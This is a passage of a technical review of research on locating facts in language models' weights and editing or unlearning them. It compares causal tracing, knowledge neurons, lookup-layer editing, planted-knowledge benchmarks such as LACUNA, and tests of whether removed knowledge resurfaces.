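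Tracing may still find roughly the right region on average. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order and ordinary language models of the same size. In both kinds, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. MEMIT edits also worked best in about those layers, but the match was inexact, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports a closer match in models that process speech, where layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects also gave better edits.

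These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who compared individual facts rather than averages. How much it helps to know the rough region depends on the editing method. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used trained editor networks, as BiasEdit does, on Gemma 3. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% in the last three layers. The largest difference on any measure was between 75.0 for the traced layers and 70.9 for the last three.

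### Editing the layers that look a fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) accept that tracing is a poor guide to editing but argue that a different kind of localisation is a good guide. They divide recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, fairly early MLP layers add information about a subject, such as the fact that an athlete plays basketball, to the subject's vector. In the extraction stage, later attention heads and MLP layers carry this information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer.

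Methods such as causal tracing score a component by its effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues argue that this scoring favours extraction components. Editing those components may block the answer to one kind of prompt but leave the sport in the athlete's vector, where a differently worded prompt can still retrieve it. Editing the lookup layers should keep the sport out of the vector.

They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts from CounterFact, the benchmark that Hase and colleagues used, and the sports of 1,567 athletes. To find the lookup layers for sports, they trained a probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport. Probe accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, so they chose the MLP layers in that range.

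CounterFact has too many possible answers for such a probe, so the researchers first looked for components that act directly on the output, then for MLP layers that affect the output through those components. They trained only the chosen parts, with the same number of trainable weights whether those parts were chosen by lookup, by tracing or at random.

In one task, the models had to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often they still gave the right sport, both in the prompt format used in training and in four-option multiple-choice questions.

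| Parts trained | Original format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Parts chosen by a gradient estimate of patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Lookup editing did far better than tracing-based editing on multiple choice, but training the whole model, without localisation, worked nearly as well as lookup editing. It scored about 9 percentage points lower than lookup editing on multiple choice and 2 points lower on general knowledge. Most of the difference between lookup and tracing therefore arose because the tracing-based edit carried over badly to a new format.

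Lookup editing had a larger advantage when Guo and colleagues gave 16 or 64 athletes a new sport. On multiple-choice questions, it beat the other localisations by more than 40% at producing the new answer. It also did best on multiple choice with CounterFact facts. On the original prompts, all the localisations did about equally well, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings. Hase and colleagues would have missed the multiple-choice difference because even their paraphrased prompts asked the model to complete a sentence.

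### Retraining the edited models

Guo and colleagues also tried to restore the old knowledge by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, then tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after tracing-based edits, compared with about 20% after lookup editing.

This is weaker support for lookup editing than it seems. Guo and colleagues describe training the whole model, all MLP layers, random parts or random MLP layers as competitive with lookup editing. The experiment therefore shows that the parts found by tracing were a bad place to edit, but not that the lookup layers were an especially good one. The other tasks couldn't settle this, because every model relearned completely when the edit had covered all the players of one sport, and none recovered more than 7% on CounterFact.

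Probes gave further evidence. After tracing-based edits, a probe could still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly, but after lookup edits it did much worse. However, Guo and colleagues had chosen the lookup layers for sports because probes could recover the sport there, so a change in the probe's results is partly expected.

Their explanation for tracing's failure is also only partly supported. In an experiment with 16 CounterFact facts, causal tracing chose parts containing 36% of the weights in the lookup layers and 30% of those in the extraction MLPs. A mask trained to remove about 6 million of the chosen weights removed 0.15% of the extraction MLPs and 0.13% of the lookup layers. Causal tracing evidently selected a mixture of both. The gradient estimate of patching fits the explanation better, since it selected 60% of the extraction MLPs and only 9% of the lookup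 layers.

### Different questions, different neurons

Whether researchers look for layers or neurons, they usually assume that a fact has one location. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this by asking for the same fact in several ways. They searched for knowledge neurons separately for each wording, then calculated

consistency = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

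If three wordings select neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 7}, two of the seven neurons (3 and 5) appear in more than one set, so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29.

Most facts in Llama 3 8B scored much lower. Three search methods agreed that 77% of them were inconsistent, with average scores of about 0.03, compared with 55% in Llama-2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. Even the facts classed as consistent in Llama 3 averaged less than 0.2, because the threshold was very low. Dai and colleagues had avoided the problem by discarding neurons that didn't recur across most wordings of a fact, which also hid how many such neurons there were.

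The low scores could partly reflect errors in the search. All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared weakness. Chen and colleagues therefore also edited Llama 3, setting the weights of neurons found with one wording to zero and testing the model on the other wordings. The erasure scored 0.30 out of 1 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones.

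Erasing the neurons found for every wording raised the second figure to 0.40 but doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues found a better compromise by favouring neurons whose scores were high on average and varied little between wordings. Erasing these gave a score of 0.30 on other wordings and raised perplexity by 9%. So even for "inconsistent" facts, different wordings seem to share some neurons, though not enough to erase the fact cleanly.

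Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons change with a question's wording because attention selects which neurons the model uses to answer it. When they weakened the strongest attention scores for one wording, the activations of the neurons found with that wording fell, while those of neurons found with other wordings hardly changed.

Causal tracing has a similar problem with wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", at layer 16 for a second wording and at layer 20 for a third. This is only one fact, but a shift of eight layers matters for ROME, which edits a single layer.

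### Are capabilities easier to locate than facts?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, go further and argue that individual facts can't be localised at all. They wrote 1,000 CounterFact facts in five ways each and located them in GPT-J with three methods. On average, two wordings of a fact shared 37.3% of their knowledge neurons, 32.7% of the layers chosen by tracing and 7.2% of their "parameter chains". A parameter chain is a set of connected components that remains after researchers remove every connection with little effect on the answer. (These figures come from the detailed results. The paper's introduction assigns different ones to the three methods.)

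Low overlap alone doesn't prove that the selected parts are irrelevant, so Huang and colleagues also used another set of facts to repeat the tests that had supported each method.

- **Knowledge neurons.** Doubling the activations of the selected neurons made the right answer more likely for 85.1% of facts, compared with 72.3% for random neurons. Switching them off made it less likely for 72.4% of facts, compared with 82.6% for random neurons.
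- **Layers.** ROME edits worked about as well at other layers as at the one ROME normally uses.
- **Parameter chains.** When the model used only the chain for a fact, the right answer came first 12.3% of the time. The successful chains contained 2.6% of the model's parameters on average, or more than 150 million weights for one fact.

The first test measures how often the probability moved in the expected direction, but not how far it moved. Dai and colleagues measured the size of the change in BERT and found a clear effect, so both results could be right. The 12.3% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the complete model answers the same questions correctly, and that rate can be low. In the MEMIT experiment, GPT-J answered only 27% of unrelated questions correctly before editing. A chain that fails to produce the correct answer on its own may still be necessary for it.

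Huang and colleagues then looked for neurons shared by a whole type of task, which they call commonality neurons. They averaged each neuron's attribution scores over many examples and kept the neurons whose averages were far from the norm. When they applied this method to each half of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two resulting sets of neurons in Llama-2-7B overlapped by 96.4%. Each set contained about 0.14% of the MLP neurons.

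That overlap is much higher than the 37.3% for single facts, but the comparison isn't fair because averages over hundreds of problems vary less than scores from one sentence. The overlap shows that the search is repeatable, but a repeatable search can still pick out the wrong thing, as Wanda's ranking did.

These neurons clearly affect the model's performance. Switching them off in Llama-2-13B lowered average accuracy on three tasks from 26.1% to 7.8%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Training only these neurons in Llama-2-7B for ten passes over the data gave an average of 42.1%, compared with 24.4% for training the same number of random neurons.

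It is much less clear that the neurons found for each task represent separate capabilities. In Llama-2-7B, the neurons for classifying film reviews overlapped by 43% with those for recognising emotions in text and by 42% with those for mathematics. Switching off the mathematics neurons lowered accuracy on film reviews by 37 percentage points, slightly more than switching off the emotion neurons did. These may be partly general neurons, like those Yu and Ananiadou removed, which ruined both arithmetic and reading.

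The training results have another possible explanation. Training on emotion data raised accuracy on the multiple-choice mathematics test from zero to 24%, which is about what guessing would give if there were four options. The model can't have learned much arithmetic from emotion data, so it probably learned to give its answers in the expected form.

### What counts as storage?

Some of these disagreements are about evidence, and better experiments could resolve them. Dai and colleagues found that knowledge neurons had special effects, while Huang and colleagues found them hard to distinguish from random neurons. Measuring the effects of both kinds of neuron in one model would show who is right. To test whether lookup layers resist retraining better than random MLP layers, researchers could repeat the experiment with many random selections of layers and tune the learning rate separately for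 each kind of selection. Guo and colleagues tuned the rate for lookup editing, tracing and the whole model, and reused those settings for the other comparisons.

Hase and colleagues and Guo and colleagues disagree mostly about what it means for a fact to be stored somewhere. Hase and colleagues treat a fact as stored where restoring activations brings the answer back (tracing), and test whether an edit there changes the answer. Guo and colleagues treat it as stored where the model first attaches the information to the subject (lookup), and test whether an edit there also works on other kinds of question. Tracing can therefore fail the first test even if lookup editing passes the second.

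Much of the argument over single facts also depends on how "location" is defined. Suppose a model has three routes to Dana Whitlock's email address, and the wording of the question decides which one it uses. Huang and colleagues require the same parameters to appear for every wording, so they would say that the address has no location, while Chen and colleagues would say that each question has its own. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour and leave a developer with the same work. To correct an outdated address, the developer may only need to find one layer where an edit overrides all three routes. To erase the address, the developer has to disable every route or find an earlier point on which they all depend.

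## Does editing work better when the storage location is known for certain?

Researchers could not check a proposed location against the true one in any of these disputes. Chen and colleagues judged one attribution method by another for Llama 3, which is circular because methods that agree may share the same error, and when they disagree nobody can tell which is wrong. Testing whether edits succeed at the location a method identifies is not much better, since ROME's edits succeeded at almost every layer.

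Researchers can be certain where knowledge is stored if they plant it themselves. They choose some of a model's weights, freeze all the others, and train the model on text that was not in its earlier training data. The trained model differs from the original only in the chosen weights, so restoring their old values would remove the new knowledge completely. Researchers can then test whether a localisation method finds the right weights and, separately, whether editing those weights works better than editing others.

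### Can search methods find planted text?

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, ran the first systematic test of this kind. They used models trained on older text and 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the COVID-19 virus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, randomly chose 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors across all layers, and trained only those until the copy had memorised the sentence. They then tested how well each localisation method identified the neurons responsible.

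The table shows recall, the share of planted neurons that a method found when it could select as many neurons as the researchers had planted.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, 1% planted | GPT-2 XL, 0.1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7% | 47.5% | 36.8% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 19.3% | 35.4% | 39.9% | 48.5% |
| Switching off one neuron at a time | 4.1% | 14.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
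| Integrated gradients | 4.3% | 13.8% | 12.8% | 29.3% |
| Size of activation | 2.1% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 34.0% |
| Random | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Every method beat chance, but even the best missed more than half of the planted neurons in these two models. Because each method selected as many neurons as had been planted, more than half of its selections were also wrong. Integrated gradients, the basis of the searches for knowledge neurons and privacy neurons, found between 4% and 29% of the planted neurons.

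Hard Concrete and Slimming both train a mask over all the neurons together to find a small set with which the model can still reproduce the sentence. Hard Concrete also pushes the mask's values close to 0 or 1. The other methods score each neuron separately. Switching off neurons one at a time measures each neuron's own effect exactly, yet it did no better than integrated gradients in GPT-2 XL. The main weakness of scoring neurons separately therefore seems to be that it doesn't account for how they work together, not that gradients are inaccurate.

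Recall may somewhat understate how well the methods work. Training changes all the chosen vectors, but the model might need only some of them to recite the sentence, and a method that correctly left out the unneeded ones would have lower recall. Chang and colleagues argue that unneeded vectors are less likely when they plant a sentence in fewer vectors. Recall did rise for every method when they used 0.1% of the vectors instead of 1%, even though the recall expected by chance fell tenfold.

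The researchers also tested the methods on passages that models had memorised in their original training, such as poems, software licences and contact details. The location of these passages is unknown, so they switched off the neurons each method selected and measured how well the model could still reproduce memorised text. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons chosen by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and by 14.7 points on other memorised passages. With integrated gradients, accuracy fell by 32.3 and 4.9 points respectively. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

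The methods ranked in much the same order on planted and natural text, which is some evidence that the planted test is a reasonable guide to a method's performance. But in GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. The search may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for many addresses, in which case no search could isolate a single address.

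### Three localisation methods against random neurons

Finding the right neurons is only useful to a developer if changing them gives a better result. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this, first with existing localisation methods and then with planted knowledge. (A different Lee led the study of PII features in medical records.)

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, and then tried to make the models forget a tenth of the set. MemFlex, WAGLE and a score based on activation size each selected 10% of the value vectors. They used NPO to train only the selected vectors, and compared the results with training a random 10%.

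Unlearning methods are hard to compare because one may forget more while another retains more. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights of each unlearned model with those of the original in steps of 5%, which gave a series of models from untouched to fully unlearned. They measured each model's extraction strength, which is roughly the largest share of an answer that the model can complete from the tokens before it. If the model must be given the first two tokens of a ten-token answer to complete the rest, the extraction strength is 0.8. It should be low for the forget set and high for the retain set. Plotting forgetting against retention gives a curve, and a larger area under it means a better balance between the two.

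The second measure in the table is TOFU's score for forgetting quality, taken when the model's general usefulness has fallen to 95% of its original level. Values closer to zero are better.

| Value vectors trained | Area, Llama | Area, OLMo | Forget quality, Llama | Forget quality, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 | −14.9 | −14.1 |
| Chosen by activation size | 0.522 | 0.542 | −16.8 | −14.4 |
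| Chosen by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 | −16.0 | −16.5 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 | −16.6 | −15.2 |

Random vectors did best in every column, although their lead over WAGLE in the first column is within the variation between random sets. A developer who used any of these methods on TOFU would have done at least as well by choosing vectors at random.

One objection is that both methods had to score value vectors here, whereas WAGLE normally scores individual weights and MemFlex scores modules. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with WAGLE in its original form, which selects 80% of the weights. Its area was 0.532, compared with 0.536 for random weights. This is a weak test, because any two sets that each contain 80% of the weights share at least three-quarters of their members. A test with only 5% of the value vectors is more informative. WAGLE was slightly ahead on area, at 0.526 compared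 with 0.521, but behind on forget quality, at −16.8 compared with −14.3.

Research on image classifiers suggests the same. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compared weights chosen by a saliency score with an equal number of random ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the choice of weights made almost no difference to how well the forgotten class could be recovered from the model's internal representations, with an average gap of 0.6 percentage points.

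### The true region against a random region

These comparisons might only show that the methods look in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues therefore planted the knowledge, so that they could skip the search:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, updating all its weights. This is the model that ideal unlearning would bring back, because it has never seen the forget set.
2. They randomly chose 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set.
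3. They made the model forget that set again by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Training the same vectors is the oracle condition, in which the method is told the true storage location.

They did this with NPO and three other unlearning objectives. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent, DPO trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know", and RMU pushes the model's activations on forget-set questions in a random direction. The table gives the area under the curve, averaged over five repetitions.

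| Objective | Llama, random region | Llama, true region | OLMo, random region | OLMo, true region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Across all 16 comparisons, including those using the forget-quality measure, the true region had the better average in nine and the random region in seven, and no p-value was below 0.31. Five repetitions are too few to rule out a small advantage for the true region. But the averages in each pair differ by at most 0.007, while the choice of objective changes OLMo's score by up to 0.2. The result was similar for synthetic personal records, where the random region scored 0.473 and the true region 0.482 (p = 0.44).

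Restoring the old values in the true region would undo the planting, so a perfect edit exists there. Training may fail to find it, because all four objectives measure the model's final answers or activations, not its weights. To give training a more direct target, Lee and colleagues trained each MLP layer in Llama to reproduce the output it had before planting. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because it requires the model that unlearning is meant to recover. Even with this target, the random regions did about as well as the true one.

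The toy layer of three neurons shows how this can happen. On "The capital of France is", its activations are 2, 1 and 0.5, and its output is (4.5, 3.5). Suppose planting changes neuron 1's value vector from (2, 0) to (3, 0), which raises the output to (6.5, 3.5). A developer can undo this by restoring neuron 1, but changing neuron 2's value vector from (0, 3) to (−2, 3) also brings the output back to (4.5, 3.5).

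The two repairs differ on other prompts. When the activations are 1, 0 and 1, planting moves the output from (3, 1) to (4, 1). Restoring neuron 1 corrects this too, but changing neuron 2 has no effect because that neuron is inactive. Changing neuron 2 also leaves the planted change in the model, so further training that happened to move neuron 2 back would expose it again. Lee and colleagues didn't test what happened after further training, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or another part of the model cancels it out.

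### Does precise unlearning prevent details from resurfacing?

LACUNA, a benchmark released in July 2026, tests this with the personal details of invented people. Its creators planted the details in versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They randomly assigned individual weights to six masks that don't overlap, each covering 5% of the model, and let each group of people's details update only the weights in its own mask. (Gradient routing uses a similar technique to decide during training where a model stores something.)

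They then tried to remove one type of detail, such as email addresses, with AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO. They also built an oracle that uses gradient difference but changes only the weights in the correct mask.

LACUNA measures localisation precision by scoring every weight on how much unlearning changed it, or on how far unlearning reversed the planted change. Precision is the probability that a random weight inside the mask has a higher score than a random weight outside it. Suppose two weights inside the mask changed by 0.4 and 0.1, and three outside it changed by 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02. The inside weight changed more in five of the six pairs, so precision is 5/6, or 0.83. A method whose changes were unrelated to the mask would have a precision of about 0.5. LACUNA reports each method's highest precision across several ways of scoring the weights.

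The table shows the results for email addresses. "Still correct" is the share of tokens in the supposedly forgotten addresses that the model still predicted correctly.

| Method | Still correct, 1B | Still correct, 7B | Change in MMLU, 1B | Change in MMLU, 7B | Precision, 1B | Precision, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
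| SimNPO | 17.7% | 9.8% | −1.8 | −28.8 | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0.915 | 0.911 |

SimNPO made the smaller model forget much of the data, even though its precision in targeting the right weights was barely above chance. A model's answers are therefore weak evidence of whether unlearning changed the right weights. The oracle's precision was high because it could change only weights inside the mask.

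LACUNA's design also partly explains the low scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex. LACUNA scatters each mask evenly over the model, so every layer and module contains about the same share of masked weights. Choosing particular layers or modules, as these methods do, therefore can't improve precision. The two methods could still have changed the masked weights more than the other weights in the layers or modules they chose, but they didn't.

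The oracle didn't forget best in every case. For phone numbers in the larger model, it left 11.0% of tokens correct, compared with 1.1% for SimNPO, though SimNPO again lowered the MMLU score by about 31 points. The forget and retain sets always contained different types of detail, because some methods struggled to separate details of the same type. LACUNA therefore doesn't show that even an oracle could remove Dana Whitlock's email address and keep her colleagues' addresses.

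After unlearning, LACUNA tests whether forgotten details resurface. It trains each model to answer questions about other people, whose details the model had memorised but which were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. It then prompts the model 200 times for the details of 100 people it was supposed to have forgotten, and counts how many people's details appear at least once.

The oracle leaked the fewest people's email addresses, SimNPO leaked some, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. However, AlphaEdit's result is weak evidence about resurfacing. The smaller model still predicted 63.2% of the address tokens correctly before the extra training began, so much of what leaked had probably never been removed.

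The pattern didn't hold for every type of detail. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted resurfacing as well as the oracle did. After unlearning with MemFlex, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked no phone numbers, although MemFlex's precision there was 0.500. A model can therefore pass this test even if unlearning didn't target the right weights.

LACUNA also lacks the comparison that Lee and colleagues made, which trained a random region of the same size with the same objective. Its oracle differs from SimNPO in using gradient difference, in changing 5% of the weights instead of all of them, and in changing them in the right place. Any of these differences could explain why it did less damage or leaked fewer addresses. To show that the location was responsible, researchers would also have to run gradient difference on a random 5% of the weights or on one of the five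 masks that hold other people's details.

### Predicting the effect of an update

A developer may not need to know where a model stores something if they can predict which weights are most useful to change. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems.

The researchers planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B by training either the model's own weights or an added LoRA module. A localisation score identified which of the two held a fact almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981 (the same kind of measure as LACUNA's precision). The researchers then used NPO to remove each fact, once by training LoRA and once by training the model's own weights, with about 6 million trainable parameters each time. LoRA gave the better result for 35 of 36 facts. Editing where the fact was stored gave the better result for only 17 of the 36.

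Those 17 matches mostly reflect LoRA's advantage, so they are weaker evidence against localisation than they seem. If the researchers planted half of the facts in each place, as their 18 test pairs suggest, a method that nearly always wins will match the storage location about half the time, however accurate the localisation is. The experiment shows that the kind of update can matter more than where the fact is stored, but not whether one group of ordinary weights is a better target than another.

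Qian and colleagues propose an Intervention Score for that choice. It estimates what the first small step of unlearning would do if it changed only one group of weights, which in their main experiments is a single value vector. Let w be the group's weights and u the direction that the unlearning objective gives them, so that a step of size η changes w to w − ηu. For a small step, the loss on a set of test examples q changes approximately in a straight line:

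loss_q(w − ηu) ≈ loss_q(w) − η(g_q · u)

Here g_q is the gradient of that loss with respect to the group's weights. Leaving out the step size, which is the same for every group, the predicted effect is

e_q = −(g_q · u)

If g_q is (2, −1) and u is (−2, 1), their dot product is −5 and the effect is 5, which means the loss will rise. A rise is good for examples the model should forget and bad for examples it should keep. The researchers calculate the effect for four sets of examples: the forget set, the retain set, other behaviour they want to protect, and neutral text. They combine the results as

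score = (e_forget − max(e_retain, e_protected, 0)) / (|e_neutral| + ε)

The numerator subtracts the worse of the two kinds of damage from the useful forgetting. The denominator lowers the score of groups that affect everything, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Two invented value vectors show the effect, ignoring ε:

| Value vector | Forget | Retain | Protected | Neutral | Score |
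|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.25 |

Vector B would produce more forgetting, but A ranks higher because its effects are more specific. The division can also give a high score to a vector that would achieve very little if changed. For example, a forgetting effect of 0.1 and a neutral effect of 0.001 would give a score of 100. The estimate also applies only to the first step, while the experiments on TOFU ran for 200 steps.

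This score depends on the unlearning objective, unlike a score for where a fact is stored. On a dataset derived from TOFU, the sets of vectors chosen for two objectives, NPO and SimNPO, shared only about a quarter of their members.

Because the best vectors may change during training, Qian and colleagues added a second step, DIR-R. Late in training, it tries replacing 1% of the selected vectors for a few steps. If this looks promising, it tries replacing up to 10%, runs every option to the end of training and keeps the best. One option is to change nothing, so DIR-R can't do worse than the fixed selection on the measure it uses to choose. It adds little, though. In gradient-difference runs, where scores averaged about 102.5, the mean gain was 0.16 and the median gain was close to zero.

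### Where the Intervention Score works and where it fails

Qian and colleagues tested the full method on LACUNA's 7-billion-parameter model. They scored each run by how much the model forgot minus the damage to what it should keep. The scale of the scores depends on the objective, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Objective | Intervention Score with DIR-R | Rival selection methods |
|---|---|---|
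| NPO | 6.19 | 5.76 (Projected Causal), 5.50 (MemFlex), 5.35 (activation size) |
| SimNPO | 1.78 | 1.27 (Activation-Down), 1.27 (MemFlex), 1.21 (FILA) |

Its average score was better in all six comparisons, and it also did better in most of the individual runs. But the scores are unstable. In another set of runs with NPO, Projected Causal averaged 6.54, so its results varied by more than the 0.43-point difference between the two methods in the table.

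Intervention Score lost its advantage with gradient difference, the objective that LACUNA's oracle uses. Five of eight rival methods had a higher average, and the best, Projected Causal, led by 7.1 points. Most of that gap came from people's birth cities, on which all eight rivals did better than Intervention Score, by 5.9 to 28.5 points. Without birth cities, Intervention Score was 0.01 points ahead of Projected Causal but lost five of the nine runs. When the researchers repeated this comparison with new random seeds, Projected Causal led by 0.86 points.

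The choice of weights clearly mattered on LACUNA. Among ten ways of choosing value vectors, random choice came second from last with NPO and last with SimNPO, where it scored 1.04 compared with 1.75 for the best method.

The better methods for selecting whole vectors on LACUNA probably did well largely because they found vectors where an update has useful effects, which the Intervention Score is meant to predict, rather than because they found where the details were planted. A value vector with 4,096 entries would contain about 205 weights from any one mask, give or take about 30, and so would nearly every other vector of that length. Planting may have changed those weights more in some vectors than in others, but their number hardly varies.

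On the TOFU data, choosing vectors at random came third of ten with both objectives, ahead of WAGLE, MemFlex and a score for storage location. The Intervention Score method beat it by less than 0.01 points. These results agree with what Lee and colleagues found on TOFU with other models. It's unclear why random vectors do well on TOFU and badly on LACUNA, because the benchmarks differ in their data, their models and how the models learned the information.

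### Why the planted experiments disagree

The experiments that compare different places to unlearn planted knowledge differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Experiment | Where the knowledge was | Compared with | Objective | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 10% of value vectors | An equally large random region | WGA, NPO, DPO and RMU | Balance of forgetting and retention | No detectable advantage for the true region |
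| LACUNA | 5% of individual weights | Other methods, without an equally large random region | Gradient difference for the oracle, other objectives for the rest | Forgetting, retention and resurfacing | Oracle best on email addresses, level with SimNPO at preventing numbers from resurfacing |
| Qian and colleagues, Qwen | LoRA or the model's own weights | The other of the two | NPO | Forgetting minus damage | LoRA better almost regardless of location |

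Lee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they changed only the location. By their measures, knowing exactly where the knowledge is stored helps a developer little or not at all. LACUNA's results don't contradict this, since its oracle's better balance may come from the small size of its update or from its objective.

Editing the true location may still affect whether removed knowledge resurfaces after further training. In the toy layer, both repairs gave the right output for the tested prompt, but only one removed the planted change. If real models behave like this, edits to Lee and colleagues' true and random regions would look equally good until the models were trained further. Researchers could check this by running LACUNA's resurfacing test on models edited in each region. For now, the evidence that precise unlearning lasts longer comes mainly from the email-address results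 of an experiment that lacked the necessary control.

### Is planted knowledge like natural knowledge?

Planting forces a model to store facts in weights it might not otherwise have used. LACUNA's models couldn't reliably memorise the personal details when training could change only 1% or 2% of the weights, and even with 5% they memorised fewer than when it could change all of them. Lee and colleagues chose 10% because their models then learned about as well as with full training. They acknowledge that their findings may not apply to models that learned the same facts with all their weights.

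Lee and colleagues spread both the true and the random region across the whole model, so neither was concentrated in any particular layer. This could make the true location seem less useful than it is, because in ordinary training, facts may collect in places with a special function, such as the lookup layers that Guo and colleagues edited. Comparing two scattered regions can't show whether editing such a layer would work better.

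Planting knowledge could also make localisation look more promising than it is, because planted knowledge has a sharp boundary and natural memories may not. When Chang and colleagues switched off a fixed number of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model forgot much more of a memorised passage if they spread the neurons over 47 layers than if they took them all from one. The only exception was the lowest layer they tested, where switching off that many neurons also badly damaged the model's memory of other passages.

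## Do localised edits last, and do they disturb other behaviour?

Most developers change a model again after editing it. They compress it to run on cheaper hardware, fine-tune it for a new task, or edit it for another purpose. Whether the first edit survives depends partly on whether it erased the knowledge or only suppressed it. Erasure removes the information from the weights, while suppression leaves it there but keeps it from reaching the output, as in the late-layer edit that hid Dana Whitlock's address. Suppression may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it lasts only as long as the weights that hide the information keep their values.

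The model may give the same answers in both cases, so researchers need other tests. LACUNA's resurfacing test trains the edited model further and checks what knowledge returns. Deeb and Roger propose giving an attacker some of the supposedly removed facts and checking whether the attacker can recover others that nobody could guess from them. Researchers can also examine the weights.

### Looking for the concept in the weights

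Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and OLMo, for value vectors that promote the vocabulary of a single concept. One vector in Llama, for example, promotes "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "wand". They added random noise to each vector and kept it only if this changed the model's answers about its concept but not about five other concepts. The resulting benchmark, ConceptVectors, has 285 vectors, 105 of them from Llama. They published the study in 2025 as *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*.

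They then used several methods to make the models forget each concept, and compared the tokens each vector promoted most strongly before and after. The overlap is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. With lists of 200 tokens, an overlap of 0.99 means one token has changed. The last two columns show how closely Llama's answers matched its original ones, where 1 means identical.

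| Method | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO with a penalty for other changes, value vectors only | 0.983 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| MEMIT, with a meaningless new answer | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Ablating the concept's vector | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

The two fine-tuning methods changed the answers greatly but left the concept vectors almost intact, even when training could change only value vectors. MEMIT altered the vectors more. Ablation added noise to the concept's vector and then applied gradient ascent to that vector alone. This removed nearly all the original tokens.

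However, ablation didn't remove everything the model knew about the concept. Llama's answers about it stayed closer to the originals than with any other method in the table, probably because other weights also hold information about it. Ablation also wasn't very selective, since answers about other concepts changed almost as much. The gradient ascent may have caused much of this damage, because the noise alone had passed the selectivity test. Ablating a random vector barely changed the answers about the concept, so the selected vectors do matter.

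An intact vector is good evidence that fine-tuning left some of the knowledge in place, but it doesn't show how easily the knowledge would return. Fine-tuning may also have changed other weights that hold the concept. The benchmark covers only concepts for which Hong and colleagues could find a vector, so it provides little evidence about a single phone number.

### How rounding can undo an edit

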